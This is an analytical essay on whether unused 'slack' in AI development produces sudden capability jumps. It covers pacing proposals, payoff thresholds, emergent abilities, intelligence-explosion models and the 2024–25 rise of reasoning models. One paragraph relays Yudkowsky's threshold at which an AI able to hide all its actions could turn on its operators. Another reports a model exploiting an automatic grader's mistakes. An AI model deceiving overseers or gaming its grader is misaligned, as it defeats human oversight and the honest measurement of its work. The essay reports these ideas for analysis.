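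Conjecture, an AI safety company, answered that markets only approach efficiency, and only when competition is heavy and informed people work at it. Few researchers were at the leading edge of AI, and they faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. The company also denied that anyone can separate using up slack from adding new abilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason in steps before it answers. A small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Developers then trained models to reason this way, and the models became much more capable.

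The market argument doesn't easily explain this example, because the trick took almost no effort to try and still went largely unused. The example also supports Christiano's fear of abrupt change, since developers adopted the trick quickly once they knew about it.

One critic recalled Christiano making an efficiency argument earlier, that commercial researchers would already be working on human feedback if the lack of it were keeping chatbots from selling. The critic said this memory might be wrong, but thought ChatGPT's success had refuted the argument. Christiano gave more of the credit for that success to ChatGPT's convenient interface and to progress in the underlying models that the public had overlooked. He expected people to notice that progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

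The two sides mainly disagree about how much lost progress comes back. If a hold lasts T years and developers later recover a share k of the progress they missed, everything afterwards arrives

(1 − k) × T

years late. If k is 1, the hold buys no lasting delay and people get less warning. If k is 0, progress continues at its old pace and everything comes T years later. Christiano expected catch-up to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down, while Conjecture thought that even a small early delay could postpone catastrophe by a good deal.

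### The holds of 2026

Altman argued in 2023 that an early start on AGI was safer, partly because less unused computing power would have built up. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had paused its own model training after a security breach at the software company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman was also saying by then that developers might have to limit the pace of progress. OpenAI began training the model behind its mathematics results on 28 August. The pause didn't prevent rapid progress, but Altman didn't say how long it lasted, so nobody can work out how much of that progress was catch-up.

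In spring, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was too good at finding flaws in software, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A company that withholds a model can still use it, so this kind of hold creates private slack. Google had created the same kind of slack a few years earlier by holding back its chatbots, for more commercial reasons.

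In June, Anthropic supported a wider pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier ..." stopped together (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The market argument implies the same, because rivals will use visible slack that one developer leaves alone. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one.

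More than a thousand of the companies' own employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. The letter, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

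Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably, but objects that Amodei wanted to help set the speed of a race his own company was winning. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. A slowdown that firms agree among themselves resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less, so antitrust law makes it harder for a small group of developers to leave slack unused together unless a government tells them to.

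In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing laws to slow development, though he still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". One law would make developers wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the wait itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to work on its alignment. Amodei called that delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than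 a few months apart.

### How much time would these holds buy?

The six-week delay stores up very little slack. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. This makes k about 0.94 in the formula. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

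The waiting period works better because it keeps the newest models out of research. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The delay to office-work AI is longer because each generation of models has to wait before it can help with the next. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and nobody has tested Lifland's forecasting model on a real hold.

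How much slack a restriction stores up depends on whether its limit moves with progress or stays fixed. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag, which limits researchers to models of a certain age, from a freeze, which permanently bars them from using models above a fixed level of ability. With a 90-day lag, researchers are always 90 days behind the best model, and if the rule ended they would gain 90 days of progress at once. With a freeze, which matches Christiano's case almost exactly, the gap keeps widening for as long as developers train better models for other uses.

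Amodei's proposal is a 90-day lag, so it should store little slack as long as progress is steady. But if AI itself sped up progress tenfold, the lag would hold back about two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

Opinions about catch-up don't match the usual sides in the debate. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a "blunder" to stop AI and then resume in a worse position, but is more open to adjusting the speed to how well institutions cope. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, and a deal with China during it, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown in America alone would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less capable models to copy or steal.

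Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America can slow down without losing to China because it has about nine times as much AI computing power. Parrack is treating stored slack as a reserve, but the same computers would let America accelerate suddenly if it decided to race again.

### Cars, medicines and other licensed uses

Regulation also stores up slack in particular industries, where a product may work before anyone is allowed to sell it. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but it didn't get permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive on, so regulation may not explain the whole delay. New medicines need years of trials, however quickly a company designs them.

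Companies tend to exploit this slack slowly. Regulators usually approve one city, device or treatment at a time, and a company with a new permit still has to build cars or persuade hospitals to change how they work. Some of the delay also produces information. For example, a drug trial shows whether the drug works. So even if regulators suddenly became much more willing to approve AI products, most industries would probably take years to adopt them.

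Because of such barriers, Yudkowsky expects experimental AI to be far ahead of anything on sale, so the economy could look almost normal until an AI became able to act without anyone's permission. He points out that countries could already grow much richer by opening their borders and building more houses, but the law forbids it. This slack is visible and valuable, yet it has lasted for decades because competition can't force anyone to use an illegal opportunity.

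But licensing rules also influence where AI gets used first. A developer that faces years of approvals in medicine can sell programming tools immediately, and it doesn't need permission to use AI in its own research. A sudden takeoff of the kind Christiano described would need nearly the opposite rules, ones that let AI improve freely for other purposes but kept it from helping with AI research.

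## What if an ability is worth little until it passes a threshold?

An AI product that nobody forbids may still earn nothing because it isn't good enough yet. In 2021 Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations well, which he thought almost worthless economically. If he was right about such systems, the argument for early use fails at its middle step, because nobody builds the partial version for profit. Slack then accumulates until someone can afford to build the full version.

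AI Impacts illustrates the worry with boats, which may improve steadily without being able to reach the next island, until one more small improvement gets somebody there. In the earlier example of an AI system worth $1 billion, the same thing happens if the weaker version is worth less than about $33 million.

### The gun that has to reach 500 metres a second

AI Impacts answers with the earlier gun example. Suppose today's guns fire at 100 metres a second, and extra speed helps only slightly except at 500, where a gun becomes a hundred times more useful. Makers will put effort into passing 500 until the faster gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce, so value for money will not jump even though bullet speed may.

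The formula for break-even dates shows how large the jump in speed could be. Say the 500-metre gun would cost $800 million to develop today, and the cost halves every year. If the gun were worth only $1 million, like one just below the threshold, somebody would develop it after 9.6 years. Because it is worth $100 million, somebody develops it after three. The threshold brings the date forward by

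ln(R) / ln(g)

years, where R is the ratio of the value just above the threshold to the value just below it, and g is the factor by which costs fall each year. Here R is 100 and g is 2, so bullet speed jumps 6.6 years ahead of its trend. A payoff threshold can therefore cause a jump in what a technology can do even when competition works perfectly.

The reply also works only if makers know where the threshold is, investors will fund them until they reach it, and rivals compete the gain away. These conditions may not hold, and the table shows what happens to the same gun when one of them is missing.

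| Situation | Gun developed after | Cost | Value per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed makers compete and can raise the money | 3 years | $100 million | 1 |
| One maker has no rivals and could earn 10% a year elsewhere | 6 years | $13 million | 8 |
| Investors will risk only $10 million | 6.3 years | $10 million | 10 |
| Nobody knows that 500 metres a second matters | 9.6 years | $1 million | 100 |

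The argument is weakest when makers don't know about the threshold. They improve their guns at the usual pace and one day find that the guns are worth a hundred times what they cost. For AI, a lot therefore depends on whether developers can tell in advance when an ability will become useful.

### Steep curves that look like thresholds

Many apparent thresholds come from jobs in which every step has to work. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

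p^n

With 20 steps, the job succeeds 12% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, 36% if each works 95%, and 82% if each works 99%. A customer who tried the system at 90% and again at 99% might think it had suddenly learned the job.

But if the error rate halves every year, the success rate takes more than three years to rise from 12% to 82%. The change is no more sudden for longer jobs. A 100-step job succeeds 13%, 37% and 82% of the time when each step fails 2%, 1% and 0.2% of the time. Its success rate follows almost the same curve as the shorter job's, about 2.3 years later.

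How much a given success rate is worth depends on what a failure costs. If a user gains V from a success and loses F from a failure, using the system is worth

pV − (1 − p)F

with p now standing for the chance that the whole job succeeds. This is positive once p is above F / (V + F). If a failure costs nine times what a success earns, the system has to succeed 90% of the time. If it costs only a tenth as much, 9% is enough. In both cases the system starts to pay at a definite point, but just past that point the gain is tiny, and it grows as the system improves.

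### Can developers see a new ability coming?

The same calculation is central to a long dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

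One of their examples shows that experts can badly misjudge a threshold. In a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when it saw a single worked example. OpenAI's researchers thought the model's design might be the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later did much better with a similar design and about three times as many parameters.

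Another example counts against the idea that cheap pilots reveal good methods. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to reason in steps beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. A developer who tested the method on a small model would have concluded it was useless.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. If a five-digit answer counts only when all five digits are right, the score follows the p^n curve even while the model's error on each digit falls smoothly. When they retested GPT-3 models on arithmetic and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests,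 appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. It also doesn't settle the economic question, because customers often care about the all-or-nothing score, as when one wrong digit makes an invoice wrong. But if the underlying errors fall predictably, developers can estimate when whole answers will start to be right, and AI Impacts' reply depends on their being able to do so.

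Later research has supported both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on two sets of exam questions rose sharply once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and that giving partial credit did not remove the turning point. Scaling laws forecast that error well, so once such a threshold is known, it might still be possible to predict when a model will cross it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, split into a group that could handle longer additions and a group that couldn't. A graph could therefore show smooth or sudden progress depending on which runs it included.

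Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs learned it at each of the two largest sizes. The change coincided with new attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model draws on. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the model saved shortly before the change, that version gained most of the ability.

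Such internal changes might give warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when an ability would appear in individual training runs by watching for a known precursor inside the model. The method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers have already identified, and Howe tested it on small models. The largest models that Baherwani and colleagues examined were also small, with less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Whether abilities emerge suddenly is still contested, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers can forecast some abilities, but they have no general method for listing the ones they haven't thought of.

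### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's main example is a nuclear pile, which has a threshold that no change of scoring would remove. In a pile, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and k is 0.999, practically none are left after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, there are about 22 million. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to behave similarly, with each improvement leading to too little further improvement to sustain the process until a small change makes it lead to more than enough.

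The first pile to cross the threshold, built by Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago in 1942, did so gently. According to *Cascades Cycles Insight*, k was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase. Growth is slow just above the threshold because doubling takes about

0.69 / (k − 1)

generations, or more than a thousand in Fermi's pile. But the safe range was narrow. Some neutrons emerge only after a delay, which slows the reaction down. If k had been about 1% higher, the pile would no longer have needed those neutrons, and the intensity would have doubled in a fraction of a second.

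Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that an AI able to improve itself explosively in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Yudkowsky agreed, but they disagreed about whether the slower system would come more than two years before the faster one, as it would have to for its slow improvement to matter. Christiano's natural guess was that the time needed would halve each year, so it would fall from two years to two hours in about 13 years. Yudkowsky thought the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement might be a month, or even an hour.

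The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the discussion, also framed the disagreement in terms of how long an AI system, left to itself, would take to improve itself explosively. A system like GPT-3 would never do so, however long it ran, but at some point later systems would. Yudkowsky expected the first of these to need only a short time, while Christiano expected the first to need a long time and later ones progressively less.

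The nuclear comparison is imperfect, since extra neutrons don't change k, whereas a better AI may be better at making further improvements. Economists often model this kind of feedback as

dA/dt = c × A^r

where A is the AI's ability, c sets the speed, and r determines how strongly present ability affects further progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that growth is exponential when r is exactly 1. If r is any higher, A reaches infinity at a definite date, at least on paper. The table takes c as 1 per year and starts with A at 1.

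| r | A after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | Infinite |

The value r = 1 is a true threshold, but the three cases are hard to tell apart after a year, because they differ by about 10% and measurements of AI ability are much rougher than that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from growth measured over a limited period. Crossing the threshold causes no immediate jump, which supports Christiano's view. But people may not know they have crossed it, so smooth growth would give them less warning than he hopes.

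The same work adds that growth can become infinite only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks quickly towards zero. Developers need months to design and train a new model. AI may shorten that a great deal, but some minimum will probably remain, in which case growth can be extremely fast but not infinite.

Yudkowsky also described a threshold in an AI's ability to deceive its operators. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from them would have good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. Once it was certain it could hide everything, it could act against them. Competition doesn't help here, since no company earns money by releasing an AI that is slightly worse at deceiving its owners. Weaker systems might still give some warning if they tried too early and failed.

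### When does AI become competitive with people?

Many technologies have thresholds, so anyone who expects a jump in AI's value needs to explain why AI would be different. AI Impacts considers one possible reason, which is that people do most of the world's valuable work, so an AI slightly worse than people might earn little, while one slightly better might replace them everywhere.

The group answers that people differ widely in skill and that the gap between person and machine varies by task. An AI can therefore overtake a poor translator years before a good one, and a good translator years before a surgeon. In a forecast described by Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, which is very fast but still gradual.

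Uneven skills might still cause jumps. By the time a driverless car is good enough at everything to replace a driver, it may be far better than any person at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them. Drivers already let computers find the way, so driverless cars won't bring a jump in navigation. The group concedes that this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer reacts very quickly but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its reactions.

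When people and AI work together, the speedup also rises steeply as AI takes over the last of the work. If AI does a share f of a job instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the job goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. It goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times at 99%, with the remaining human work as the only limit. Christiano expected that people would be contributing only modestly by the time they left the process altogether. Yudkowsky answered that this poorly described how cars replaced horses or how programs overtook people at Go.

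### Did nearly good enough systems earn money?

Driverless taxis closely resemble the gun example. A taxi company gains little from a car that drives itself most of the time, because it still has to pay somebody to sit behind the wheel. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, eleven years before it opened its service to the public. But Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Companies did spend heavily in advance, as AI Impacts would predict, but several gave up before they reached the threshold.

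Private drivers were willing to pay for a much less capable system. From 2022 Tesla charged up to $15,000 for software it called Full Self-Driving, although owners had to keep watching the road. An imperfect ability that was nearly worthless to one kind of customer was therefore valuable to another.

Waymo also found a way to lower the threshold. Yudkowsky had suggested that cars able to handle 99% of situations would work well in new cities built around them, but he thought nobody would be allowed to build such cities. Waymo instead began in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and little rain, and added harder places later. Its service grew from about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. That growth was rapid, but it took two years and followed a long period of smaller trials.

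Coding assistants are a better test for AI in general, because a programmer usually loses only a moment when one fails. In 2021 Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly reach an income of less than $10 million a year, which would then double annually. Yudkowsky made no firm prediction, but said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, like Codex.

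GitHub began selling Copilot, an assistant based on Codex, in June 2022 for $10 a month. GitHub researchers reported the next year that programmers accepted nearly 30% of its suggestions. Although most suggestions went unused, Copilot had over a million paying users by October 2023, worth roughly $120 million a year at $10 a month each. Anthropic's Claude Code, which can write and test whole changes to a program, went on general sale in May 2025 and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year within six months.

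Christiano was right that weak versions would sell first, but he greatly underestimated how much they would earn. Yudkowsky could fairly call Claude Code's first six months a jump in income for one product, though by then programmers had been paying for weaker assistants for three years.

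## How was the slack in reasoning training and inference computing used in 2024 and 2025?

Some of the difference between early Copilot and Claude Code comes from a way of training models that developers hardly used before 2024. It is the best recent test of the argument for early use, because the slack was large and cheap to exploit, and part of it had been publicly known for two years. Researchers had known since 2022 that a language model solves harder problems when asked to work step by step, but developers spent very little computing on training models to do this well or on letting them do it at length. Then OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, and within six months at least five other developers had released models of the same kind.

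### How a model learns to reason

Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for chains of reasoning that end in answers a computer can check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a very simple version, which DeepSeek used to train a model called R1-Zero. The model gets a problem in mathematics or programming and tries it 16 times. Each attempt earns a reward, r, mainly for a correct final answer. The training program then gives each attempt a score,

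A = (r − m) / s

where m is the average reward of the 16 attempts and s is their standard deviation. It adjusts the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right and only right answers earn a point, each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody shows the model how to reason.

After 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had become much longer, and it had begun to check its work and try other approaches when it got stuck. Each round used 32 problems, and the model made about 5.3 million attempts in all, at roughly four cents each.

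The method has a weakness that helps explain its timing. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem with probability p gets at least one success in 16 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^16

If each sampled answer has a 15.6% chance of being correct, as it did for R1-Zero at the start of training, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is 93%. That falls to 15% if each answer has a 1% chance, and to under 2% if each has a 0.1% chance. A weak model can therefore learn only from easier problems.

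Inference-time scaling uses up inference slack by letting a trained model compute longer. Little of this slack could be used before o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that choosing the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt. GPT-4o could produce more text, but it seldom detected its own mistakes, so the extra text helped little until models were trained to reason.

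### Why did nobody use it in 2022 or 2023?

The basic idea of reasoning training was public by 2022, when Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the reasoning that led to right answers. Many laboratories could have tried it on a larger scale.

Labs probably didn't use this slack earlier partly because their models were too weak. In DeepSeek's first attempts, with general models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the answers got longer and more repetitive without getting better. The company saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more. Long answers were also impractical at first. The standard version of GPT-4 in March 2023 could handle about 8,000 tokens, including the question. On one set of contest problems, R1 used almost 8,800 tokens on average and more than 18,000 on the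 hardest.

Many researchers wanted to train models by grading every step of their reasoning, or by searching through possible steps as AlphaGo searches through moves. DeepSeek tried both and abandoned them. It found that it was hard to say where one step ended, and that a model trained against an automatic grader learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. As with scaling in 2020, people could see the slack but disagreed about how to use it.

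A few laboratories had started work on reasoning models well before o1 came out. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* mentions reports that OpenAI had worked on them since 2023. Demis Hassabis hinted in June 2023 that DeepMind was researching something similar, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek ran a trial on a small model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, and raised its AIME score from 7.9% to 22.3%.

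The delay between step-by-step prompting and o1 is therefore shorter than it looks. The prompting technique was two and a half years old when o1 appeared, but the models and long answers that made reasoning training worthwhile were much newer. Gradualists still have to admit that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally from August 2022 and that a reasoning model took another two years. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that time was spent on real difficulties rather than other priorities.

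### How quickly did rivals follow?

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The company did not say how much computing the training had taken, and it hid the model's chains of reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. But it published two graphs showing that o1's AIME score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. Rivals could now see that the slack was real, even if they didn't know exactly how OpenAI had trained the model.

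Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model eleven weeks later, and Google released an experimental one three weeks after that. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and xAI and Anthropic released reasoning models in February.

| Model | Release | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | AIME 2024 score | Price per million tokens of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Little or none | 9% | $10 |
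| o1-preview | September 2024 | Not published | 45% | $60 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Not published | 79% | $60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | $294,000 | 80% | $2.19 |
| o3 | April 2025 | About ten times o1's | 92% | $40, cut to $8 in June |

The price per token understates the cost of a reasoning model's answer, because reasoning models use many more tokens. R1 used about twelve times as many as GPT-4o on the same contest problems. If o1 used as many tokens as R1, an o1 answer cost over seventy times as much as one from GPT-4o. People paid for o1 anyway, as Christiano would expect. R1 lowered the cost per answer to about three times GPT-4o's.

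DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, which covers 147,000 hours of chip time, including the work on R1-Zero. Developers normally begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the cost of pre-training R1's base model at about $5.3 million, so the reasoning stage added less than 6% to that cost. Epoch AI had earlier guessed that the reasoning stage cost about $1 million.

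Staff at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Whether or not those answers helped, OpenAI's lead over a free equivalent lasted about four months. Investors reacted a week after R1's release by selling Nvidia's shares. The Scientific American article also quotes a researcher who thought R1 might have inspired almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

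### The o3 preview

OpenAI demonstrated o3 on 20 December 2024, fourteen weeks after it announced o1. The most surprising result was on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The o3 preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

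By AI Impacts' method, the gain of 70.7 percentage points equals nearly 57 years of progress, since OpenAI's models had been gaining 1.25 points a year. But that is a poor trend to extend, because it runs only from 0% to 5% and covers one family of models. Programs that simply tried many possible rules had reached 50% years earlier. By the end of 2024, a combination of small programs entered in a contest had scored 81% on a similar set of puzzles. OpenAI had also trained the preview on many of the test's public examples.

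The o3 preview was more a laboratory demonstration than a product. ARC Prize later estimated that it cost about $26 a puzzle at the lower setting and $4,560 at the higher one, where the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. A person would charge about $5. *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, from ARC Prize, explains that the o3 customers could buy four months later was a different model. For a few months, people could see what using the slack might achieve before anyone could afford to use it, which is roughly the warning gradualists hope for.

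### How much does more reinforcement learning buy?

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the slopes of OpenAI's two graphs. A hundred times as much computing at inference took o1's score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning took it only from about 33% to 66%, which is roughly half the slope. If both lines continued, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In general, multiplying the training by k is worth about as much as multiplying the number of tokens by

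√k

OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, so o3 should perform as well as o1 would if it wrote about three times (√10) as many tokens. Ord found this result in OpenAI's graph comparing the two models.

This still took little compute for the gain it brought, because developers had started from so little. Suppose reinforcement learning begins with 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Each row of the table multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by ten and brings the same gain.

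| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Total training cost | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

xAI suggested at the launch of Grok 4, in July 2025, that it had already reached the third row. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite there but probably not far off, so he expected one or two more cheap jumps in reasoning ability and then the end of cheap scaling. He also tried to work out what a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take. In pre-training it took about 100 times as much computing. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times as much inference is worth about the same, and by Ord's rule that equals a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, such a run would use five years of the world's electricity.

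Ord's rule is based on very little data. OpenAI published training curves for only one kind of test, and Ord has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning. He infers a tenfold increase over o3 because o3 needs three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This inference assumes his rule, so it can't confirm the rule.

A more basic objection is that inference can't always replace training. If 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning were worth only 100 times as many tokens, a model without that training ought to catch up with a reasoning model when given enough tokens, but GPT-4o did not come close with 64 attempts. Ord agrees that the training lets a model use a long chain of reasoning well, so the ratio probably holds only between models that have already had a fair amount of it. His point about money still holds, because a company pays for training once but for longer answers every time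 somebody asks a question.

The poor slope may also be partly temporary. During R1-Zero's training, the length of its answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, n. The total computing, C, therefore grew roughly as n², and

log n = ½ log C

If a model learns a fixed amount each time the number of rounds doubles, the growing length of its answers would be enough to halve the slope. Developers could try to keep answers shorter, or spend more on better problems and less on extra attempts. They had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was so cheap, so the 2024 curves may make reinforcement learning look worse than it will be.

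### When would the cheap growth run out?

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025, as quoted by Epoch AI, that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", and that companies were quickly raising their spending towards hundreds of millions. Epoch AI estimated how long this could continue. Computing for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, while the computing in the largest training runs grew only about fourfold a year. Once reinforcement learning took up most of a run's computing, its growth would have to slow to the rate of the run as a whole.

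At tenfold every four months, reinforcement learning grows a thousandfold in a year and so gains on the largest runs by a factor of 250. Epoch AI then thought that R1's reasoning stage had taken about 6 × 10^23 operations, and the largest runs used more than 10^26, or about 170 times as many. That gap would close in

ln(170) / ln(250) = 0.93 years

or about eleven months. (DeepSeek's own, lower figure would add nearly three months.) Epoch AI's forecast was that growth would slow within a year or so, and xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests that one company got there even sooner.

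If going from 1% to 10% cost almost nothing, it is hard to see under the market argument why OpenAI didn't do it at once. Computing was probably not the main obstacle. OpenAI used this slack in steps because reasoning training also needs a large supply of problems that are hard but not impossible for the model, with answers that a program can check. People had to find or write those problems, and engineers had to learn how to run the training on a large scale.

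### Did the conditions for early use hold?

The seven assumptions behind the argument can each be checked against this case.

| Assumption | Did it hold? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The slack is visible | Partly | Step-by-step prompting was public in 2022, but nobody published a recipe as good as o1's until January 2025 |
| It is divisible | Yes | DeepSeek tested small models first, and OpenAI increased the training about tenfold between o1 and o3 |
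| It is open to rivals | Yes | Six developers had released reasoning models within six months of o1 |
| It is fundable | Yes | The reasoning stage cost much less than the base model |
| Its use is permitted | Yes | No law or agreement restricted it |
| The builder can capture the gains | Only briefly | DeepSeek was soon charging about a twenty-seventh of o1's price |
| A partial version pays | Yes | OpenAI sold o1-preview although it failed more than half of the AIME |

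The efficient-market argument describes events after September 2024 well and earlier events less well. Once OpenAI had shown that the slack existed, competitors exploited it about as fast as they could. Before that, the kind of reasoning training that eventually cost DeepSeek $294,000 went unused for many months, at least in public, although several companies could easily have afforded it.

The $294,000 figure for R1 leaves out the base model, failed attempts, staff and earlier experiments, which is partly why, by Christiano's $X test, R1 looks like a huge bargain that everyone had overlooked. DeepSeek could also go straight to a method it knew could work, while OpenAI had to find that out and presumably paid much more.

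### A jump, a faster slope or neither?

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed very roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1 on three tests of mathematics and science. The central estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was similar, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Epoch AI thinks reasoning is plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on those tests.

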